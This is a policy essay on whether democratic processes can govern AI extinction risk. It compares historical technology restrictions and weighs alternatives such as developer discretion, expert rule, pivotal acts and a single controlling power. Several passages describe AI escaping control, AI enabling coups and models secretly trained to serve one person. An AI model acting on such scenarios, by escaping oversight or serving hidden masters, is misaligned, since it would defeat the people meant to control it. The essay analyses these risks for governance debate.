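American policy on risky pathogen research has changed direction several times. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" experiments, which make a pathogen more transmissible or deadlier, hope to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics fear that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

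In January 2012, flu researchers began a voluntary year-long pause on experiments that might make flu viruses more dangerous. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House suspended new funding for such experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses. The government held public meetings and commissioned a study of about a thousand pages on the risks and benefits. In December 2017, it lifted the funding pause and assigned a health department panel to review proposals.

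The public could follow the debate about the policy but couldn't see how it was applied. The health department didn't name the panel's members or publish their reasoning. In February 2019, Science magazine revealed that the panel had approved two H5N1 projects with no public announcement. People who had accepted the new system because it promised careful review couldn't check whether it kept that promise.

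A broader policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a pause elsewhere until officials replaced the Biden policy. He gave them 120 days, and they missed the deadline.

These decisions have some democratic standing because elected presidents were responsible for them. But Congress never wrote the limits into law, so each administration could undo the previous one's decisions. The rules also relied mainly on federal funding for enforcement, so a privately funded laboratory could ignore many of them, just as Biogen could have ignored NIH's guidelines.

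### Which restrictions lasted

| Case | Who decided | What the public knew | Time taken | What was restricted | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Presidents and prime ministers, with the Senate's consent in the US | Much about fallout, little about accidents | 18 years from Hiroshima | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Yes, among the three original signatories |
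| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | City council, on a citizens' board's advice | A great deal after June 1976 | 8 months from the newspaper story | The riskiest experiments | Mostly, despite the accidental repeal |
| Biological weapons | Nixon, then governments by treaty | Little | Just over 5 years from Nixon's decision to the treaty's start | Making and keeping the weapons | Not in the Soviet Union |
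| Embryo research | Parliament, on a committee's advice | A great deal | 12 years from the first birth | Research after 14 days | Yes |
| Pathogen research | White House and health officials | Something about policy, little about approvals | 3 years from the ferret experiments | Federal funding | Lifted in 2017, and a new pause in 2025 |

Public knowledge seems to have mattered a great deal. American voters pressed their government to stop fallout but not to prevent nuclear accidents, because they didn't know that bombs had nearly exploded. In Cambridge, a leak from inside Harvard alerted the public after the classified advertisement had failed to. In both the fallout and Cambridge cases, scientists who disagreed with the official position informed the public. Laws that protect whistleblowers in AI companies would serve the same purpose.

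Limits also worked better when outsiders could check them. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and an inspector can count the days since an embryo's fertilisation or ask which strain of bacteria a laboratory uses. Biological weapons are harder to check because a vat for growing anthrax looks much like one for making vaccines, and without inspectors the Soviet Union could hide dozens of facilities. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would also be hard to check, unless regulators translate it into tests that an inspector can apply.

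The restrictions that lasted also required fairly small sacrifices. Governments that stopped atmospheric tests could still test underground, and the restriction on British scientists barely affected their work for 25 years. Biogen preferred Cambridge's rules to uncertainty elsewhere. None of these examples shows a democracy making the owners of a technology give up something worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as a strict limit on AI might.

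A formal role for the public was less important than these conditions. Only Cambridge gave a panel of residents a central part, and the test ban worked without one. Elected representatives made most of the decisions, often on the advice of a small committee. But Cambridge was the fastest of the five to reach a lasting rule, partly because the research that worried people stopped while the panel worked. Delay usually helps those doing the research, but the pause kept Harvard and MIT from establishing theirs before the city decided.

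### Famine, natural disasters and COVID-19

The economist Amartya Sen claims that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, which is the record that Cremer and Kemp cite. He argues that a government facing elections and a free press loses power if it lets people starve, and that newspapers warn it early. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, whereas independent India has had severe food shortages but nothing on that scale. In China, officials afraid to report bad harvests helped cause the famine of 1959–61, which killed perhaps 30 million people.

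Critics such as the political scientist Olivier Rubin dispute the claim that functioning democracies don't have famines. Rubin points to Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. A defender can reply that these governments weren't functioning democracies or that too few people died for it to count as a famine, but if defenders change the definitions after each counterexample, no evidence could disprove the claim. The weaker claim that democracies rarely let hunger kill on a huge scale holds up well.

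Sen also observed that Indian voters and newspapers responded to sudden mass starvation but not to slow, familiar deprivation. He and Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary hunger and disease killed so many more people in India than in China that every eight years the difference exceeded the death toll of China's great famine. An AI catastrophe would be sudden, like mass starvation, but the danger would be invisible beforehand, and voters could not punish anyone afterwards if nobody survived.

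Natural disasters show a similar pattern. The economist Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that democracies suffered fewer deaths from disasters. But Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparation, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Democracies may therefore be better at responding to disasters than at preventing them, and an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to respond.

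Every country faced COVID-19 within months, so democracies and autocracies can be compared on the same threat. In official figures, autocracies had fewer deaths per person, which could mean that they controlled the virus better or that they concealed deaths. But Guilhem Cassan and Milan Van Steenvoort found that death rates were about the same once they allowed for characteristics that countries had before the pandemic. For example, democracies tend to have older populations, and the virus killed mainly old people.

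The data are poor as well. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal times, against 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Counting these "excess deaths" avoids relying on governments to label causes of death correctly, but many countries don't register all deaths, so statisticians had to fill the gaps with models. Undercounting happens in democracies too. The estimate for India was 4.7 million, about ten times the official count, and the Indian government rejected it.

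A study's end date also changes its result. One that stopped in 2021 would count China as a success, because China reported very few deaths until it dropped its restrictions in December 2022. Researchers have estimated that more than a million people died in the following weeks.

Death tolls from Covid-19 also differed greatly among democracies. In the first two years of the pandemic, New Zealand had fewer deaths than normal, while the United States had about a million more. A 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries and territories found that infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other more, but had no clear association with the quality of democracy. This doesn't prove that trust saved lives, since a government that performs well may earn trust. Still, the finding gives a practical reason to care about legitimacy, because people who accept a decision are more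 likely to follow it when it is inconvenient.

### Why the record cannot settle the question about AI

Only survivors can study history. If some decision about a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to add it to the table, so the absence of such cases says nothing about how likely they were. Even for disasters that leave survivors, a clean record proves little. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949. The chance of getting through 77 years without one would be

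0.99^77 ≈ 46%.

If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 0.1%, the chance of avoiding one so far would be about 93%, only about twice what it would be at a yearly chance of 1%. We therefore can't confidently infer from survival alone whether governments managed the weapons well or were lucky. Near misses such as the one at Goldsboro are more informative, but governments kept many of them secret.

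Five cases are also very few. Even if the five were a random sample and had all gone well, the true success rate could be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, because people write histories of famous disputes but rarely of quiet failures. Most also come from the United States and Britain in the second half of the twentieth century, so they can't show how other democracies would have done.

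Most of these technologies also advanced more slowly than AI. Parliament took 12 years to legislate on embryos, and when it finished, scientists still could not grow embryos to the age limit it set. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it would quadruple in the eight months Cambridge took, which was fast by comparison. Biologists had agreed to stop the riskiest work while others debated it, but AI developers have made no comparable agreement.

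Governments also faced fewer private interests with these earlier technologies than they do with AI. They owned the nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1976 most American recombinant DNA research took place in universities that depended on a single public funder. Frontier AI belongs mainly to companies that compete for customers and can spend heavily on elections. Biogen's experience offers some hope that firms will accept strict rules if those rules are stable, but Biogen wanted permission to open a factory, while an AI company may have to accept that it can't build its next product.

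AI is in some ways easier to control than earlier dangerous technologies. Anyone with modest equipment can grow bacteria, but training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so an inspector would know where to look. That advantage will shrink as training becomes more efficient, and it doesn't help with a model that someone has already copied.

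## Whether the alternatives to democracy carry a higher risk of extinction

Democratic decisions about AI could fail to prevent a catastrophe and still be safer than any alternative. This is roughly the view of Andrew Critch, the existential risk researcher who is "bullish" on democratic processes. In May 2023 he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%. A commenter on his post, puzzled that he felt good about processes he expected to end in extinction, asked whether the alternatives were even worse. Critch replied that they were, "specifically worse even in terms of probability of human extinction".

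The commenter then asked why. Critch's posts suggest several reasons, which apply more strongly to some of the main alternatives than to others. Society could leave the decision to developers, give it to appointed experts, let one actor stop all the others by force, or put one government in charge of AI everywhere.

### What Critch's figures mean

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch estimates a 15–25% chance that a single AI system escapes control and causes extinction. He estimates about a 50% chance of extinction through a slower process that begins after companies and governments have AI systems that obey them. The systems compete on behalf of their owners, people gradually lose control of the world economy, and some mixture of pollution, resource depletion and war then kills everyone.

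Critch also thinks humanity has less than a 10% chance of surviving without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI. He calls the chance of an adequate effort "small but worth pursuing", and his other figures set a minimum for it. Suppose that survival is certain with adequate regulation and 10% likely without it. If *g* is the chance of adequate regulation, an overall survival chance of 20% requires

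g + 0.1(1 − g) = 0.2,

so *g* is about 11%. If regulation raised the chance of survival only to 60%, *g* would have to be 20%.

The 80% figure is therefore mostly a forecast that the world will fail to regulate AI, not an estimate of how dangerous AI would be if a public set a limit and developers kept to it. Critch uses "democratic processes" broadly, to include public discussion, free speech and peaceful protest as well as formal decisions. He explains little about how he reached his numbers, so they are best treated as one researcher's judgement.

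Still, the breakdown suggests why Critch distrusts the alternatives. If most of the danger comes from competition between obedient systems, a company can't remove it by making its own AI obey. Rivals have to accept common rules, and they are more likely to accept rules they helped to make. Critch also thinks that powerful people and institutions usually increase the danger when they pursue grand strategies instead of working as part of society. He counts unfairness and unemployment as matters of survival, because people in a society that is falling apart can't cooperate on anything, including AI.

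### Developers' discretion and the unilateralist's curse

If each developer decides for itself whether a model is safe enough, the least worried developer in effect decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even when all the actors want what is best for the world. In their model, any one of several actors can take a step alone, and each estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, one large overestimate is enough for somebody to take it.

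One of their examples is the European rabbit. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who released a small number in 1859 and expected little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of *N* independent actors has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

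P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 11 developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a project, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%. If the project needed approval from at least six of them, the chance of a mistake would be about 6 in a million.

As with Condorcet's jury theorem, that improvement depends on the developers making mistakes independently. But developers hire from the same universities and use many of the same safety tests, so one flawed test could mislead them all. In the table below, each developer still has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, and some of that 5% comes from an error that all 11 make together.

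| Chance of an error that all 11 share | At least one wrongly goes ahead | A majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 6 in a million |
| 2% | 30% | 2% |
| 4% | 14% | 4% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Majority rule still helps when developers share some of their errors, but it can't reduce the risk below the chance of a shared error. When they share all their errors, voting makes no difference.

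The vote also has to bind every developer. If one ignores it, the chance of a mistake is at least 5%. If three ignore it and err independently, the chance is at least 14%. Voluntary coordination among American companies would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved if a few developers elsewhere stayed out.

A vote among developers alone would have another bias. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who judge a project harmful may never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the ability would exclude them. For example, an AI researcher who refused to build frontier models because they seemed too dangerous would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues also mention, without endorsing it, the moral case for giving a vote to everyone the project would affect. Including outsiders could make the decision more accurate as well as fairer, if they knew enough to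 judge.

The same arithmetic can work against safety. Suppose an agreement to slow AI down needs all 11 developers to sign, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing. The agreement would fail 43% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of spoiling as another form of the curse and cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example. A democratic process that gave every participant a veto over safeguards could easily be more dangerous than one that decided by majority.

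Developers who know about the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict every kind of agent. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, an actor who shares the decision with three others should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. But a company has the opposite incentive when it may lose customers to a less careful rival while it waits.

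A more serious objection, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, is that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have deferred to authority too much, in which case some rash individuals would have been a useful counterweight. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up their concession.

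The historical average is a poor guide to extinction risk because most lone inventors and rebels who were wrong did limited harm, and other people learned from it. Whistleblowers are a special case because they usually give others the information they need to decide, but even disclosure can be reckless. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy from proper public scrutiny. They took a risk on behalf of the whole world to make nuclear policy more democratic.

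### Government by experts

An agency of appointed experts could avoid the unilateralist's curse. If one regulator decided for all 11 developers and had the same 5% chance of error, the risk of a wrong decision would fall from 43% to 5%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest actor decides. The rule removes the bias towards action as long as everyone obeys it, but it doesn't protect the group from the tallest actor's mistakes.

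A voting panel, whether of experts or citizens, would do better than a single official if its members' errors were partly independent. The curse is therefore a reason to make decisions collectively rather than separately, but not a reason to prefer the public to experts. Experts who don't face elections may also find it easier to impose sacrifices now for the sake of safety later. Many economists think independent central banks have kept inflation lower for this reason. Porter and Gibbons similarly argue that elections encourage short-termism.

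Technocracy may well go wrong over time. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for developers or hope to, so an agency could gradually come to see the risks as the industry does, and voters couldn't remove its members for this. Developers and foreign governments might also resist a limit that nobody had voted for. But a legislature can be captured too, as the money in the 2026 elections suggests. Officials can also make daily decisions independently while elected representatives set their goals, as happens with central banks.

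Critch's claim is hardest to defend when the alternative is technocracy. He gives no argument that competent regulators would be more likely than voters to let humanity die out. The best case for democracy here is that the public can get much of what technocracy offers by setting the limit on acceptable risk and leaving most of the work to experts, and can also remove an agency that has failed.

Neither arrangement removes the unilateralist's curse between countries. As Bostrom and colleagues note, if everyone obeys national law, the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to allow it. An American regulator could stop 11 American companies but would have no power over a twelfth in China.

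### Pivotal acts and the conflicts they could provoke

Some people would solve that problem by force. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, which could include a treaty. In arguments about AI, the term usually refers more narrowly to a single drastic action that one actor takes, without general consent, to remove the danger for everyone.

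The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. He suggested using a powerful AI system to "burn all GPUs", the chips developers use to train their models. He meant this to show how drastic an effective act would have to be. He argued that an AI system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop other developers from building a dangerous one a year later.

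In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch sets out an argument that he had heard from dozens of people:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the others.

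Critch accepts the first two claims, though he would blame the world, not the group, for letting other projects continue. But he denies that the third follows from them. Before a company had AGI, it would probably have other surprising capabilities it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders could then help regulate the technology, so the company wouldn't have to stop its rivals alone.

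Events since then only partly support him. Anthropic's Mythos model helped bring Washington and Beijing back to talks in 2026, but the attack on Hugging Face had led to no federal law by early December. Demonstrations of danger seem to get governments' attention well before they lead to binding rules.

Critch mainly objects that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. Rival companies would learn of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and hurry to build AGI first. The company planning the act would also have to hire people willing to break into other firms' systems, and its leaders might wonder whether those people would one day turn on them. Once the team had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use the system before someone could intervene, which Critch expects to lead to rash decisions.

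Making the plan can therefore increase the risk of extinction even if carrying it out would reduce that risk. Suppose that a company has a 10% chance of ever carrying out its plan, and that doing so would cut the risk by 40 percentage points. On average, the plan reduces the risk by 4 points. If fear of the company makes its rivals careless enough to raise the risk by 5 points, making the plan increases the risk by 1 point overall.

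Governments could react more violently than companies. A state that believed an American laboratory was about to disable its data centres would have good reason to see this as preparation for an attack. It might strike first, steal the laboratory's system or rush its own untested system into use, so the plan could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

Critch doesn't object to drastic change itself. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build these tools. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagines a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed the network on the world, and a pivotal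 process if many states and companies each built and installed part of it. He thinks a process is safer because it happens piece by piece and alarms people less.

In the first comment under the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. His criticism is fair, because a country that refuses to join faces coercion whether one company or fifty governments apply it. But fifty governments would have to agree on when to use the devices and could stop halfway if the first devices malfunctioned, while a company acting alone and in secret would have nobody to stop it.

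Other readers thought Critch had missed the real disagreement. One commenter wrote under the earlier post that people who favour pivotal acts often know the drawbacks but are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act. Another, commenting on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gave humanity's current path "a negligible chance of producing good long-run outcomes" and so wanted to keep considering both acts and processes.

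### One power in control

If one government controlled every advanced AI system, it would in principle remove most of a major source of danger, the race between companies and countries that worries Critch most. An authoritarian government could also stop a project without waiting for a parliament or a court.

The first difficulty is that no country has that much control now, and the others would resist a rival that tried to gain it, for the same reasons they would resist a pivotal act. An authoritarian government that controlled only one country would still be racing against the rest.

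The second is that a ruler who can't be removed can keep a bad policy for a long time. For example, a government might believe an AI policy is safe when it actually carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If critics expose the mistake and voters force a change after five years, the total risk is about 5%. If the policy lasts for 50 years because nobody dares to question it, the risk is almost 40%. A wise ruler could also keep a good policy that an elected government would have abandoned. But it is hard to know in advance which AI policies are good, which makes the ability to change course more valuable, though much less so if the first serious mistake kills everyone.

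AI may also make it easier to seize this kind of power. Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and obeyed whoever controlled them, a small group might need almost no one else's cooperation. The people seizing power could be generals, the leaders of a company far ahead of its rivals, or an elected president who had gained personal control of the government's systems. A developer could also train a widely used model to secretly serve one person.

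A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose its prospects, but it wouldn't be extinction, which is what Critch's claim was about. A coup would raise the risk of extinction less directly. Other countries might go to war to prevent it. The coup's leaders would also depend completely on AI systems that no independent person could inspect, and if those systems were disloyal, they would already control the army and the police.

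Democratic control doesn't rule this out. Powers to monitor data centres and shut down models would greatly help an aspiring dictator, and voters sometimes elect leaders who go on to dismantle democracy. A legislature that creates such powers should therefore split them between several bodies and let courts review their use, even if that slows the government a little.

### A break-even test

Some simple algebra shows how likely an alternative has to be to work before it is safer than democracy. Let *d* be the chance of extinction on the democratic route. Let *r1* be the chance of extinction if the alternative succeeds, *r2* the chance if it fails, and *s* the chance that it succeeds. The total risk from trying the alternative is

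s × r1 + (1 − s) × r2.

If r1 is lower than d and r2 is higher, this total is below d only when

s > (r2 − d)/(r2 − r1).

As an illustration, take Critch's 80% as the risk on the democratic route, although he meant it as an overall forecast. Suppose that a drastic alternative would cut the risk to 30% if it worked and raise it to 90% if it failed. The alternative then needs a chance of success above 0.1/0.6, or one in six. Other invented values give very different answers:

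| Case | d | r1 | r2 | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 80% | 30% | 90% | 17% |
| Success helps less | 80% | 60% | 90% | 33% |
| Failure is almost always fatal | 80% | 30% | 99% | 28% |
| Democracy is almost hopeless | 99% | 30% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Democracy has an even chance | 50% | 30% | 90% | 67% |
| Democracy is fairly safe | 10% | 5% | 50% | 89% |

Critch's pessimism therefore makes his claim harder to defend. Someone who thinks democracy has an 80% chance of failing has less to lose by trying something else. To prefer democracy anyway, he must think that the alternatives would hardly ever work, that they would help little if they did, or that their failure would almost certainly cause extinction. His arguments about fear and racing support the first and third of these views.

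The test also explains why people who agree that a pivotal act would probably fail can still disagree about attempting one. Someone who puts the democratic risk at 99% might accept a plan with a 1-in-50 chance of success, while someone who puts it at 10% would reject the same plan. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3%. If that is the risk under democracy, the alternatives look far worse. Even a plan that removed all the risk if it worked, and raised it only to 10% if it failed, would need a 70% chance of success to break even.

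Expert rule does better on this test than a pivotal act because its failure would probably be less violent. If the risk of extinction were 50% under democracy, 40% under expert rule that worked well, and 55% under expert rule that worked badly, expert rule would need only a one-in-three chance of working well to match democracy. A society could reasonably reject a pivotal act on this test and still consider giving experts more power.

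Whoever uses the test has to estimate *s*, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too. Suppose that a pivotal act's true chance of success is 10%, below the one in six it needs in the first example. Eleven developers estimate that chance independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each has about a 9% chance of estimating it above one in six, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one does and wrongly concludes that it should act. A developer whose estimate is much higher than all the others' should therefore doubt it.

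The test so far counts only extinction. Suppose a successful alternative also led to permanent dictatorship in 30% of the futures where humanity survived. Counting that as an existential catastrophe raises r1 from 30% to 51%, and the required chance of success from one in six to about one in four. Passing the test also does not answer the argument from consent, since the people who bear the risk would still have had no say.

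### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for much stronger government. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

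He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Sooner or later someone would have used the method, and then many others would have too.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

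Even a unanimous vote does little to prevent a catastrophe that any one of many people could cause. If 10,000 people could each devastate civilisation, and each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year is 63%. Cheap or stolen AI models that helped people make pathogens could create this situation. Bostrom also lists AI among the technologies that might give states a strong reason to strike first.

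His general remedy is extremely effective policing within countries and strong government above the national level. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems scan for suspicious behaviour. He thinks the public would probably support such measures after losing a few cities, but that without such clear evidence people might never be willing to act. Governments also could not build the system overnight once the danger became obvious. Even in the Cold War, when both sides accepted that nuclear war could happen at any time, decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

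This is a strong argument against relying on public opinion to respond in time. Bostrom even says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. A supporter of democracy can't dismiss this by pointing out that people would dislike it, because most people would dislike the end of civilisation more.

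But the hypothesis doesn't show that an unelected ruler should hold these powers. Bostrom wants states to be able to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and a democracy can authorise that as well as a dictatorship can. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and doesn't judge his remedies overall. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, people might never be able to try anything better.

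Comparisons of extinction risk also depend on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* counts the death of 15% of humanity, or a halving of world output for more than a decade, as devastation, and classes such events as global catastrophes. They would be terrible, but humanity could recover from many of them. Even if a permanent dictatorship prevented them, it might itself be a disaster that humanity couldn't recover from.

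The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The case for extreme measures is weaker if he is right, but if Bostrom is right, democracies need to build some of these powers before the danger is obvious. As long as training frontier AI depends on large data centres, they can begin by monitoring those centres instead of everyone's private lives.

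### Democracies that drift into disaster

A democracy could also accept a catastrophic risk without deciding to. Voters may worry more about the cost of living than about AI, a divided legislature may postpone a bill to regulate it, and each new model may seem only slightly more dangerous than the last. The total risk could then become high without anyone choosing or preventing it. Much of what happened in the United States in 2026 fits this description.

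Legislators could reduce drift by changing what happens when they do nothing. Today a developer may generally train a more powerful model unless a law forbids it, so deadlock favours whoever wants to go ahead. A law could instead require the legislature's approval to train any model beyond a certain capability threshold, so that deadlock would stop the project. This would sometimes block useful and safe systems. Passing the law would also require a successful vote, and American legislators haven't yet passed even much weaker measures at the federal level. The objection therefore remains strong against democracies as they now work.

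The objection that democracies can drift into danger also applies, to some extent, to the alternatives. Developers can drift when each waits for a rival to slow down first, and an autocrat can drift when his own officials mislead him, as the Soviet military misled Gorbachev about biological weapons. No one has shown that unelected governments are better at noticing a slow increase in danger, although they can act faster once they notice it.

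### Whether anyone could govern superintelligence

Some critics doubt that any human institution could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Chimpanzees couldn't govern humanity by holding elections, because they wouldn't understand most of what humans were doing, and people might be in the same position with a superintelligence. If an assembly set a limit on risk, the system could find ways around it that no member had imagined.

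If a superintelligence were too far beyond human intelligence for voters to govern, companies, experts or a dictator would do no better. That is a reason to decide whether to build one while the decision still concerns companies, chips and power supplies, which people understand. Voters can forbid anyone to build a superintelligence without being able to outwit it, but they need a way to enforce the ban in every country that could build one.

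This doubt is most damaging to the plan to use AGI for a pivotal act. A small group would have to control an extremely powerful system the first time they used it for something drastic, while rivals tried to stop them and no outsiders checked their work.
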